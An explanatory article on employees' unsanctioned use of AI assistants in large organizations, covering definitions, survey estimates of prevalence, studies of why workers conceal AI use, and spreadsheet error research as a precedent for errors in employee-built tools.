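# Risks of unsanctioned, employee-led AI adoption in large organizations

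## What counts as unsanctioned AI use?

Unsanctioned AI use means using an artificial intelligence tool for work without the approval the employer requires, even if no one has forbidden the tool. Typically, an office worker pastes a draft, a table or a customer's letter into a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and uses the answer in a report or an email. These assistants run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations of what a user types. The assistants cost little or nothing and open on any phone, so employees can start using them long before the IT department has reviewed them. In a large organization, colleagues who never saw the conversation then build on the figures or text it produced.

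Researchers and security agencies mostly call unsanctioned AI use shadow AI, after the older term shadow IT. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes Mario Silic and co-authors, who define it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". A governance framework here means the rules, reviews and responsible people through which an organization decides what technology it will use. *Shadow AI in Organisations* (2026) requires that the tool lacks formal approval, that the employee uses it for work, and that the use bypasses risk assessment, security review or compliance checks. This excludes an employee who plans a holiday with a chatbot and a research team that experiments in a test environment with its own access controls and separate data.

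### Two precedents

Employees have written their own software since the 1980s, when desktop computers reached the workplace. Tools such as spreadsheets and macros that employees outside IT build for their own work are known as end-user computing. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) calls the spreadsheet the "classic" example and compares it to a small program, though the people who fill in the formulas may not think of themselves as programmers. McGeady and McGouran (2009), who worked at the Irish bank AIB, trace end-user computing in *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets* to the personal computer and to packages like Excel and Access, which let people with little or no training build increasingly complex applications. Standards for testing, and for recording and approving changes, were often poor or absent. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (2008) describes how one bank tried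 to control the tools its staff had made with a written policy, training and an inventory. Employers had usually bought and approved Excel, but had not reviewed what employees made with it.

Unsanctioned AI use has a broader precedent in shadow IT. *Shadow IT* (Silic and Back, 2014) defines this as "all hardware, software, or any other solutions" that employees use inside the organization without formal approval from the IT department. Examples include a personal cloud folder of work files and a messaging app that a team adopted because the official one was clumsy. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance for technical staff from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), instead uses the term for *unknown* assets in business use. It distinguishes shadow IT from a "bring your own device" policy, under which staff work on their own phones but the organization keeps some control over its data. It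 also stresses that malice is rare and that people use unofficial tools because the official ones do not let them finish the job.

### Four forms

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), by Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, draws on interviews with 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. It identifies three ways AI enters work without review: through public assistants, through AI features in software the organization already uses, and through systems built by technically capable staff. AI agents are a fourth way.

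The simplest form of unsanctioned AI use is chatting with an assistant through a personal account, which sits outside the employer's contract, login system and logs. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, treat it as a separate category for that reason. Using a personal account can be unsanctioned even if the employer has approved a company version of the same product. The Australian interviewees most often mentioned drafting and summarizing, then looking up regulations and market conditions, and some help with code.

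A second route needs no initiative from the employee: a supplier adds a summarizer or writing assistant to an email or document program that the organization assessed years earlier. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on", sometimes with a mention in small print. *Shadow AI in Organisations* counts such a feature as shadow AI when nobody has reviewed the AI component separately, and excludes it when a data processing agreement (a contract that fixes what the supplier may do with personal data) and the organization's own oversight cover it. That seems the right line, though it means an employee can make unsanctioned use of AI without doing anything that looks like a breach. The CSIRO researchers also include approved tools that staff use for purposes no one assessed. One interviewee's example was an AI analysis that could reveal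 a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

Unsanctioned use can also include scripts and model pipelines that employees build. A program can send text to a language model through an application programming interface (API), using a key that works like a password, and *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes developers who do this with personal or team keys. A single request can introduce a new provider, while the review that should register it takes far longer. The Australian operators had come across staff "spinning up their own RAG models". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In one organization, management learned of these systems only when their builders wanted to share them.

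Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. An agent acts with the rights of the person who runs it. None of the Australian interviewees had seen an unsanctioned agent, and several ruled the idea out. The interviews are weaker evidence on agents than on chat, because senior managers can report only what reaches them, and the interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's survey of developers' computers that found agent components missing from the company's central inventory, which could be true even of a company whose managers have seen no unsanctioned agents.

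The forms also run together. A coding assistant that an employee opens under a personal account may write a script and then run it.

### Forbidden, tolerated, never mentioned

Employers' rules seldom match these cases. All of the Australian operators had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, after government advice. Some had blocked public assistants outright, while others let staff keep using them for the time being. One interviewee said, "We'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Elsewhere the subject had hardly come up, staff had no training on it, and people took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission.

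All of this is unsanctioned use wherever the organization requires approval for outside software and services, even if its rules don't mention AI. The requirement still applies when managers tolerate a tool, but the two definitions of shadow IT differ on such cases. If a manager knows that the team uses ChatGPT and lets it continue, the tool is still unapproved in Silic and Back's sense but hardly "unknown" in the NCSC's. This informal permission also leaves the employee in a difficult position if the work later turns out wrong. The hardest case is an employer with no applicable rule. *Manage unapproved AI use*, advice from the Australian government, defines shadow AI as use "outside of an official policy or approved approach", which includes use at a firm with no policy. Under the stricter wording, no AI use at such a firm is unsanctioned, though the risks are much the same.

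A formal exception makes otherwise unsanctioned AI use sanctioned. The employee requests it, and someone with the authority to do so accepts the risk of using a particular tool for a particular purpose. One Australian operator worked this way. The same assistant can therefore be sanctioned for one analyst and unsanctioned for another, and the first analyst's use becomes unsanctioned once it goes beyond the approved purpose.

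The wording of the definition matters when counting unsanctioned use. Among the surveys that Canale and Soulis collect, one found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, and another found that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. These surveys measured different things, and neither measured unsanctioned use as defined here.

### What an assistant changes

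One of the Australian interviewees called unsanctioned AI use "just a new variant of the same problem" that companies had long had with shadow IT, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (September 2026) also classes shadow AI as a form of shadow IT. The comparison is convincing as an explanation of why people do it, but less so as a description of the tool. In *From Shadows to Syntax*, Perozzo, Ravarini and colleagues (2025) place shadow IT and shadow generative AI on one continuum but argue that the risks deepen towards the AI end, from governance and data privacy to opacity and the erosion of knowledge.

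An IT department that approves an expenses system knows roughly what people will do with it. If it approves an AI assistant for drafting emails, employees can also use it to interpret a regulation, compare two job applicants or write the code for a billing run. Approving the product therefore settles little about its use, which is how employees in the Australian study came to use approved tools for unassessed work.

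A language model can also give different answers to the same request, because it usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, whereas a spreadsheet with the same inputs and formulas gives the same total every time. The supplier may replace the model between requests, and one interviewee complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want". A reviewer who repeats an employee's request therefore may not see the answer the employee saw.

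A wrong answer from an AI assistant also reads as fluently as a right one. A wrong total in a spreadsheet looks the same as a correct one too, and research has found plenty of spreadsheet errors, but anyone who doubts the total can click on the cell, read the formula and trace it back to the inputs. A sentence from an assistant has no formula behind it. The assistant can explain the sentence if asked, but the explanation is also generated text, and checking it means going to the sources. Interviewees in the CSIRO study worried that people skip this step because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said".

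Unsanctioned AI use may differ most from older shadow IT in what it leaves for the employer to inspect. Older shadow IT tends to leave an installed program, a subscription, or a file on a shared drive. Chat leaves a paragraph in a document with no sign of where it came from. The conversation may well survive in the history of the employee's own account, but the employer cannot open it. The employer therefore lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of work came from and which tool produced which part. Scripts are a partial exception because someone can read the code an employee wrote to call a model, much as they could read a macro, even if they cannot reproduce every answer the model gave.

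### What centrally governed deployment consists of

The alternative to unsanctioned use is for the organization to choose, contract for and configure AI tools itself, log their use, and state the rules for using them. Many organizations will do only some of these five things.

The contract normally includes a data processing agreement, service-level commitments and, where the customer insists, a clause that bars the supplier from training its models on the customer's data. Bello and Hastings list no-training clauses among their governance controls. The company login ties the assistant to the same identity system as email and payroll, so the organization knows which employee is using it and can withdraw access when that person leaves.

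Logs record who used the tool and when, and may also include what the employee typed and what the tool returned. If they are complete enough for someone to reconstruct the work later, they form an audit trail. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term "assurance boundary" for the limits of the systems and processes that keep data flows and decisions observable. These include logging, access control and data loss prevention (software that inspects data leaving the organization and warns, records or blocks). Software the company has licensed can still fall outside this boundary. For example, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe unreviewed features in approved software, where AI runs without the monitoring one might expect from the contract.

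A definition of permitted use covers which tools employees may use, for which tasks and with which data. David Kuo, an executive director at Wells Fargo, advises having a documented list of tools and rules on data, in *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* (Communications of the ACM). Since one assistant can do many different tasks, the rules about data and tasks probably matter more than the list.

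Finally, a named person owns the deployment and answers for its settings, its rules and what happens when it fails. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, recommends in *From Shadow IT to Shadow AI* that a board with members from several departments write AI policy and approve projects. But a board can approve a tool that no one owns a year later. Bello and Hastings propose a five-level maturity model in which approved workflows appear at the third level and named accountability only at the fourth. They built the model from the literature and stated assumptions and have not tested it on real organizations, but a gap between approval and ownership seems plausible.

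None of the five parts changes the model, so an employee may get the same wrong answer from the company's assistant as from a personal account. Any advantage of governed deployment has to come from the arrangements around the model, and it can be tested on errors, accountability and oversight. The test for errors is whether fewer mistakes enter the work, or whether colleagues catch more of them before others rely on it. The test for accountability is whether someone can establish afterwards who produced a piece of work, with what tool, and who answers for it. The test for oversight is whether the organization can see how its staff use AI and step in while that still makes a difference.

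## How common is it, and why do employees hide it?

Estimates of how many workers use AI without approval range from about a fifth to about four fifths, mostly because surveys ask different questions of different people. Some headlines also make claims about things the surveys didn't ask. All the surveys are further complicated by employees' reasons for hiding their AI use, and several experiments have measured how strong those reasons are.

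### The Melbourne survey

The firmest figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It is the source of the 44% who admitted breaking their employer's policies. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They drew about 1,000 people in each country from research panels and matched them to the adult population by age, gender and region. KPMG helped pay for the work, but the university team designed the survey and analyzed the answers.

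The 44% includes people who may have broken a rule only once. The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had used it at work in ways that broke policies or guidelines, and 56% answered never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. The 61% who avoided revealing their use of AI likewise combines 19% who did so rarely with 42% who did so at least sometimes. Both figures exclude the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. If the other 73% all answered the question about breaking policies, the 44% is equivalent to about 32% of all employees, and the 31% to about 23%.

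An employee can also use AI without approval and truthfully deny breaking any AI policy if their firm has never mentioned AI. Many firms have no clear AI rules. Only about two in five employees knew of a policy or guidance on generative AI at work, and nearly a fifth did not know whether one existed. Among AI users, 56% had used the tools without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

A more relevant question was how employees got AI tools for work. They could choose more than one answer, and 70% chose free public tools, 42% chose tools from their employer, and 18% chose public tools they paid for. Some of the 70% surely had permission, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on unsanctioned use than an estimate of it.

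Gillespie and colleagues measured misuse with an index that combined rule-breaking with careless habits, such as relying on answers without checking them. Among employees with some AI training, 63% reported misuse, compared with 46% of those without. Rates were also high among high earners (70%) and employees under 35 (65%, compared with half or fewer of older employees). These gaps persisted after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. One possible reason for the training gap is that training teaches people the rules, so they recognize when they break one. Untrained colleagues may do the same thing and sincerely answer "never".

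The fieldwork is now almost two years old, and the 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-2026. KPMG Australia's *Turning AI adoption into AI advantage* still uses the figure "almost half" for non-compliant or otherwise inappropriate use.

### Why other estimates differ

Most of the other estimates come from companies that sell something to worried employers. Lenovo, the computer maker, produced one of the lower estimates by surveying 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 staff. Between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the influence and governance of the IT function, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HCAMag, a human-resources trade site, gave only the upper end, "up to one-third", in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Lenovo's sample fits large organizations better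 than any of the others. But AI used outside IT can still be approved. For example, a marketing director may have licensed a writing assistant through the proper channels without the IT department helping to run it.

The password-manager company 1Password found that 27% of knowledge workers had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' summary, *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. In the same survey, 37% did not always follow their company's AI policies, so how common the problem appears depends on which question is reported.

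A survey by BlackFog, a security company, put use of AI tools that the employer had not sanctioned at 49%. It also found that 34% used free versions of company-approved tools, according to Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*. Using a free version usually means using a personal account, which makes the use unsanctioned, but survey respondents could easily call the tool approved.

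WireByte's *Unauthorized AI use widespread among office workers, research finds* (2026) reports that two thirds of office professionals surveyed by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, had used AI tools for work despite thinking they were not permitted to. The share was 72% at larger organizations. This is a loose measure because it counts anyone who has ever done so and relies on what employees believed about the rules. It therefore includes workers who wrongly thought a tool was banned and misses those who wrongly thought it was allowed.

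The highest estimates come from asking whether people use any tool other than the employer's. In IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, 80% of the American office workers surveyed used AI in their jobs, and only 22% relied solely on tools from their employer. If the 22% is a share of all respondents, 58% used a tool from elsewhere, not 78%, because a fifth did not use AI at work. The survey also included only people already familiar with AI tools.

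| Sponsor and source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, in Help Net Security | 6,000 employees of organizations with 1,000 or more staff, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | AI use outside the IT function's governance | 20–33% |
| 1Password, in Particle.news | 5,200 knowledge workers, 2025 | Use of unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne: Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Use that contravened policies, however rarely | 44% |
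| BlackFog | 2,000 British and American employees of organizations with more than 500 staff, published January 2026 | Use of AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| PagerDuty, in WireByte | Office professionals, published June 2026 | Ever used AI for work while thinking it was not permitted | 66% |
| IBM | 1,000 American office workers familiar with AI | Everyone except those who rely solely on the employer's tools | 78% |

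Reporting also introduces errors. PagerDuty counted people who had ever used AI against what they believed were the rules, but the headline of Hale (2026), *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*, claimed that most workers "are now using" unauthorized tools. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15%. That figure doesn't measure whether the tools were approved, yet the headline of *Shadow AI triples in a year*, from the IT services company Nasstar, described it as 45% using "unapproved tools". Hollingworth (2026), *Aussie workers are increasingly exposing customer data to public AI*, reports that 70% of Australian office workers regularly use AI "despite company policies restricting their use". This could easily be misread as 70% using unapproved tools, but a policy may restrict which data staff enter and still permit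 the tool.

One widely repeated figure comes from "State of AI in Business 2025," a study by MIT's Project NANDA. Fortune (2025) reported its finding that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies have official subscriptions. A company counts toward the 90% if some of its workers use a personal account, so the figure doesn't measure the share of workers who do. If only one employee in 400 did so, each independently of the others, a company of 1,000 people would still have at least one such user about 92% of the time (1 − 0.9975^1000 ≈ 0.92). The figure is therefore compatible with almost any share of workers, and restating it as "90% of employees" changes its meaning.

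Logs of AI use don't depend on what employees will admit, but they measure activity rather than the number of people involved. Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring for AI use, analyzed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and found that 64.5% of personal account use was for work, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026). A few heavy users could account for much of that share, but it does suggest that many people who have a personal account open at the office use it for work.

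On these numbers, between a quarter and a half of employees in large organizations have probably used AI without approval, and a smaller share do so habitually. No survey has yet asked staff of large employers all three questions needed to measure this: whether a tool required approval, whether they had that approval, and how often they used the tool in the past month.

### Why it starts and why it lasts

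The CSIRO interviews with Australian infrastructure operators are a better guide than percentages to how the habit takes hold. The researchers held one interview of 45 to 60 minutes for each of the 27 operators, ten in water, ten in energy and seven in communications. Just over half of the operators had more than 1,000 employees. The team recruited through professional networks and deliberately chose senior people because it thought they could see how informal use interacts with the organization's controls. Three researchers coded six transcripts together to agree on a common scheme, then coded the rest separately and compared their readings.

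Staff at 26 of the 27 operators were using AI tools without approval, according to interviewees. The exception credited early and comprehensive blocking. Elsewhere, interviewees described use across the whole organization, including among administrators with elevated system rights, and one admitted preparing a technical report this way. Some put the share of users at "close to 80 or 90% of people". These figures are weak evidence of prevalence. Like the MIT figure, the count of 26 includes any organization with even one known user, and the 80 or 90% is a manager's guess. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues designed the study to explain a pattern in organizations of this kind and do not claim a representative sample.

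The explanation is persuasive, though. The researchers distinguish seven drivers, most of which describe demand that the organization could not keep up with. Staff under deadline found that a chatbot saved them time, and they already had access to one ("Everybody has Gemini on their phone"). Their employer's systems, meanwhile, were often old and poorly connected; one operator still had databases from the 1980s. Utilities budget in long cycles, and an interviewee said that with five-year planning "you're not nimble enough" to take up a new technology. Another pointed out that an approved tool costs the company money.

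The remaining drivers the researchers list are leaders' enthusiasm, reviews that missed new uses of approved products, and a shortage of people who understood the technology well enough to give advice.

Several operators later provided an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, but staff kept using the public tools they had adopted as a stopgap alongside it, particularly where they found the approved one lacking. One interviewee recalled that people were already on ChatGPT by the time policies arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued". Interviewees thought that the approved tools had lowered the risk but had not stopped staff from using public ones.

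None of this explains why employees hide their AI use. The interviewees described well-meaning people with a practical problem, and we might expect such people to tell their managers how they solved it.

### What openness costs

Part of the answer is that people change how they work when someone can see them relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork in July 2025 for a half-hour job sorting images. For each image, workers gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then switch. They earned $10, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the rate, guided by a human-resources specialist's ratings. Almog randomly varied what the specialist saw. For the control group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer,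 and the workers knew this.

When their reliance on the AI was visible, workers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they did not become more selective about which recommendations to accept. They turned down advice that would have helped them, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same AI-assisted task, which should have removed any reason to look independent.

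One group also learned that the specialist had been assured of every candidate's strong record, but this made no difference. To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose which trait the public feedback on their profile would praise. When the feedback would also reveal whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. The fear seems justified, because returning workers who took the evaluator's role marked colleagues down for using AI. Three additional accepted recommendations lowered a colleague's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the evaluators earned money only for picking accurate partners.

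The AI in Almog's experiment was supplied and permitted as part of the job, so the result reflects concern about reputation, not fear of discipline. The workers also could not hide their reliance on AI, which is the option that matters most here, so they reduced it. An employee with a personal account can use AI as much as they like without their manager seeing it.

Disclosing AI use can make others trust an employee less, which gives employees another reason to hide it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, in tasks from routine communication to analysis and art, and whether the person was a supervisor or a subordinate. It made no difference whether the disclosure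 was voluntary or mandatory. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Being exposed by a third party reduced trust more than disclosing AI use did.

The experiments establish only that exposure loses an employee more trust than disclosure does. That finding may do little to persuade anyone to disclose, because an employee who stays quiet might never be found out. Staying quiet loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. If exposure lost twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, that threshold would be one half. The chance is probably well below that with a personal account, whose history the employer cannot open. Both the factor of two and the chance of discovery are assumptions, and the calculation does not account for conscience.

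People may also punish AI use even when doing so costs them money. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in Britain a small sum that they could keep or spend on destroying the bonus of a stranger who had earlier counted emojis in a grid. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had relied on a language model for every task, and they destroyed less when the person had used it less. People who said they had not used the model lost more than people whose non-use was on record, so a denial may not protect an honest worker either. Judging a stranger who counted emojis is very different from judging a colleague, though, and participants had no other information about the person to weigh against the AI use.

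The best evidence on the other side comes from Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 of the company's software engineers to review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. Each piece had a random label giving its author's rank and a note saying either that the author had used AI or that they had not. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. Rank did bias the ratings, as reviewers judged identical code to be better when its author was labeled a senior engineer.

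Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Gai and co-authors at a large Chinese technology company, where 41% of the reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers in that study rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves and was close to zero among those who did. Together, the two studies suggest that the penalty depends on whether the reviewer uses AI. Schilke and Reimann doubted that wider use would remove the penalty, which now looks too pessimistic, at least for programmers.

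The experimenters did not check whether each reviewer noticed the AI label, and reviewers mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 written comments on labeled code, so some may have missed the label. More important, AI use at Microsoft is ordinary and accepted, so disclosing it there does not mean admitting to wrongdoing. None of these experiments tested what happens to someone who discloses AI use that their employer has not approved. That person risks a reprimand as well as a loss of trust. Colleagues who use AI themselves can still trust them, but cannot prevent a reprimand.

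If evaluators do judge AI use less harshly once they use AI themselves, concealment may sustain itself. When few people are seen using AI, managers assume its use is rare and somewhat disreputable. Employees who use it then have a reason to stay quiet, so it continues to look rare. An organization could have widespread AI use and still have the norms of one where almost nobody uses it.

### Who gets told

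Employees who hide their AI use seldom hide it from everyone. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examined 1,250 interviews about AI at work, each 10 to 15 minutes long, which Anthropic had conducted using its AI model Claude and then published. In several, workers were open with peers about what they hid from managers or clients. One software developer said colleagues shared tools and tips freely, but added, "We completely hide it from management and our product people". This developer had finished a day's task in 16 minutes and had a long weekend as a result, without telling the employer. Consultants on fixed-price contracts showed each other their methods but did not show clients the time they saved.

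These cases point to a motive that the experiments on trust leave out. A worker who reveals that a day's task now takes 16 minutes may be given much more of the same work. Van Nuenen and colleagues found that when AI obscured how much effort, attention or certainty lay behind the work, workers went along with it in 822 cases and resisted in 50. When the issue was whether the work still sounded like them, or whether they could stand behind it, they went along in 464 cases and resisted in 344. A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers found the same contrast when they checked 50 transcripts by hand.

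The evidence that employees hide AI use more from managers than from peers is weaker. It comes from a close reading of a handful of transcripts, without a count, and there are exceptions. A nursery educator who had trained an assistant on their own old reports to parents did not tell colleagues, because "there's a bit of stigma around it". The general pattern is still believable. Peers tend to recognize AI-assisted work because they produce it themselves, and they do not set each other's pay or workload.

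Some people who don't mention their AI use aren't trying to deceive anyone. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more and 145 clients. The freelancers' most common practice was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Nearly two thirds of them believed that clients could spot AI work most of the time, so they took a lack of complaints as consent. Clients rated their own ability to tell at 3.11 on a five-point scale, just above the midpoint, and generally wanted freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked. Freelancers have no IT department or staff handbook, but an employee whose manager has never raised the subject could make the same mistake. Some of the 61% in the Melbourne survey who avoided revealing their use may have felt that nobody had asked. Others were no doubt hiding approved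 tools out of the embarrassment that Almog measured, so the 61% figure does not measure hidden *unsanctioned* use.

### What concealment does to the figures

Surveys miss employees who hide their AI use. If three in four users admit it, a reported 44% means a true figure near 59%, but nobody knows what proportion actually do. Almog cites work by Ling and co-authors showing that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey, where little is at stake. Gillespie and colleagues promised anonymity and still expected some under-reporting. Loosely worded questions and samples full of AI enthusiasts inflate the figures, so correcting only for under-reporting would not bring the highest vendor figures closer to the truth.

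Employees' reports about their colleagues are not a reliable way to estimate hidden use, because several people can notice the same colleague. In the Melbourne survey, 47% of AI users admitted using the tools in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of colleagues doing so. The gap could be this wide even if everyone had answered honestly.

Candor also depends on who is asking. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that workers told Anthropic's interviewer things they had kept from their managers. The interviewer had no power over them, but an employer does, so an employer that surveys its own staff should expect the lowest reported rate of unsanctioned use.

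Employees probably underreport their AI use more when the penalty for it is harsher, so surveys can mislead when used to compare companies. If 40% of staff used public assistants at a company that bans them, and half of those admitted it, a survey would show 20% use. If 30% used them at a company that tolerates them, and nine in ten admitted it, the survey would show 27%. The ban would appear to work, even though use was higher at the company with the ban. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. As AI becomes ordinary and the stigma fades, more people will admit to using it, so part of any rise in reported use will come from people who were already using it.

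## What does spreadsheet research show about errors in tools that employees build?

The harm from unapproved AI use depends on how often employees' work contains mistakes and how often someone catches them in time. Researchers have measured both in spreadsheets since the 1980s. These studies show what happens when people with no training as programmers build tools that their colleagues rely on. They can't show the effects of using a tool without approval, because employers usually approve Excel.

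### How often a cell is wrong

In most of the experiments, researchers give people a short written problem with a known answer, ask them to build a spreadsheet that solves it, and count the wrong cells. In one of these problems, the Wall Task, participants price a wall built by a crew of two over three eight-hour days, and many forget to multiply by one of those numbers. The usual measure is the cell error rate, which Panko defines in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) as the percentage of cells that contain an original error. If one wrong price causes twenty wrong totals further down, that counts as one error.

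Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has collected this research for decades, reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone (*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, 2016). Professional programmers initially make errors at a similar rate. In about 10,000 inspections of commercial software, reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. But software companies spend a third or more of their effort on testing and remove roughly 90% of the errors before delivery, whereas few spreadsheet authors test systematically.

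Spreadsheets in real use also contain many errors. Panko combines intensive inspections of 85 such spreadsheets, mostly by commercial auditors who spent several days on each, and 94% had errors. Two of the largest audits counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5% or had "major errors", so trivial slips don't explain the figure. But organizations probably pay to audit files that worry them or that a lot depends on. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out that this could bias the samples in either direction, because important files may already have been checked more than most.

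Panko's 2000 review also included tax audits of 273 spreadsheets, published in 1992, which found errors in only 11%. The auditors reported only mistakes that meant more tax to pay, and Panko thinks the older methods missed most errors. The percentage of spreadsheets found to have errors therefore depends heavily on how long the inspectors take and what they count.

### From cells to whole spreadsheets

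A cell error rate of 3.9% may sound tolerable, but spreadsheets chain calculations together, and one wrong cell can spoil the result at the end. If each cell has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. If errors occur independently of one another, all *n* cells in a chain are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

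1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each cell has a 3.9% chance of containing an error, a result that depends on 25 linked cells has a 63% chance of containing one (0.961^25 ≈ 0.37), and a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. If the chance per cell is 1%, those figures fall to 22% and 63%.

Copied formulas complicate the choice of *n*. A formula that a person or a language model writes once and someone copies down 5,000 rows is one opportunity for a mistake, not 5,000. Six spreadsheets that Pryor reviewed had between 3,245 and 144,378 formula cells, but only 37 to 351 unique formulas. At a 1% error rate, they would still have between a 31% and a 97% chance of at least one error. Pryor found these predictions hard to test because most spreadsheets come without a statement of what they are supposed to calculate.

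The Wall Task, whose model solution has 25 cells, allows a rough check of the formula. Undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, so the formula predicts errors in 43% of their spreadsheets. The researchers found errors in 35%. Business students with long spreadsheet experience got 1.1% of cells wrong, so the formula predicts errors in 24% of their spreadsheets, which is what the researchers found.

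The formula assumes that errors are independent. When they cluster, it overestimates how many spreadsheets contain errors and underestimates how many errors the worst ones contain. Suppose half of a company's spreadsheet authors never make a mistake and the other half get 7.8% of cells wrong. The average error rate is still 3.9%, but only 43% of 25-cell spreadsheets would contain an error, instead of 63%, and the faulty ones would contain more errors each. Errors can also cluster within one spreadsheet, because someone who misunderstands a tax rule will get every formula that uses it wrong.

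### What reviewers catch

Having a colleague check a spreadsheet helps less than most people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Warren Anderson planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years' experience, to find them. Between 50% and 60% noticed the easier ones, such as a missing variable, but only 6% noticed a faulty lookup and 2% a year-2000 date problem.

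A reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces a cell error rate of 3.9% to about 1.6%. The chance that 100 linked cells contain at least one error then falls only from 98% to 79%. In an experiment by Panko, teams of three caught 83% of the errors, compared with 63% for individuals. If each person's misses had been independent, three people would have caught 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much each additional reviewer helps.

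*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) tested error detection on 44 spreadsheets that students had built themselves, because experimenters may plant errors that real authors would not make. The spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 56% of them, close to the usual figure. Two automated checkers, Excel's own and a commercial product, usefully flagged an error 5 times out of 970 opportunities, although the people who ran them knew where the errors were and gave the software the benefit of the doubt.

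Most of these errors (84%) were mistakes in planning. The spreadsheet's author typed the intended formula but had the wrong calculation in mind, so the software had nothing unusual to detect. Human reviewers also missed planning errors more often, catching 48% of them compared with 69% of errors in typing or selecting cells. To catch a planning error, a reviewer has to know what the spreadsheet should calculate.

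### Why authors trust their own work

Few people who build spreadsheets ask for a serious inspection, apparently because they believe they don't need one. In a study described in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003), 35 students working alone each built a two-year income forecast and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% had made one. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

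In a second experiment, students put the chance of an error at 49% before they started and 38% after they finished. Panko's explanation is that people notice the mistakes they fix but don't know how many remain. They also fail to account for how small risks accumulate. The same students estimated a 12.5% chance of getting any single cell wrong, which would give a 25-cell spreadsheet a 96% chance of containing an error.

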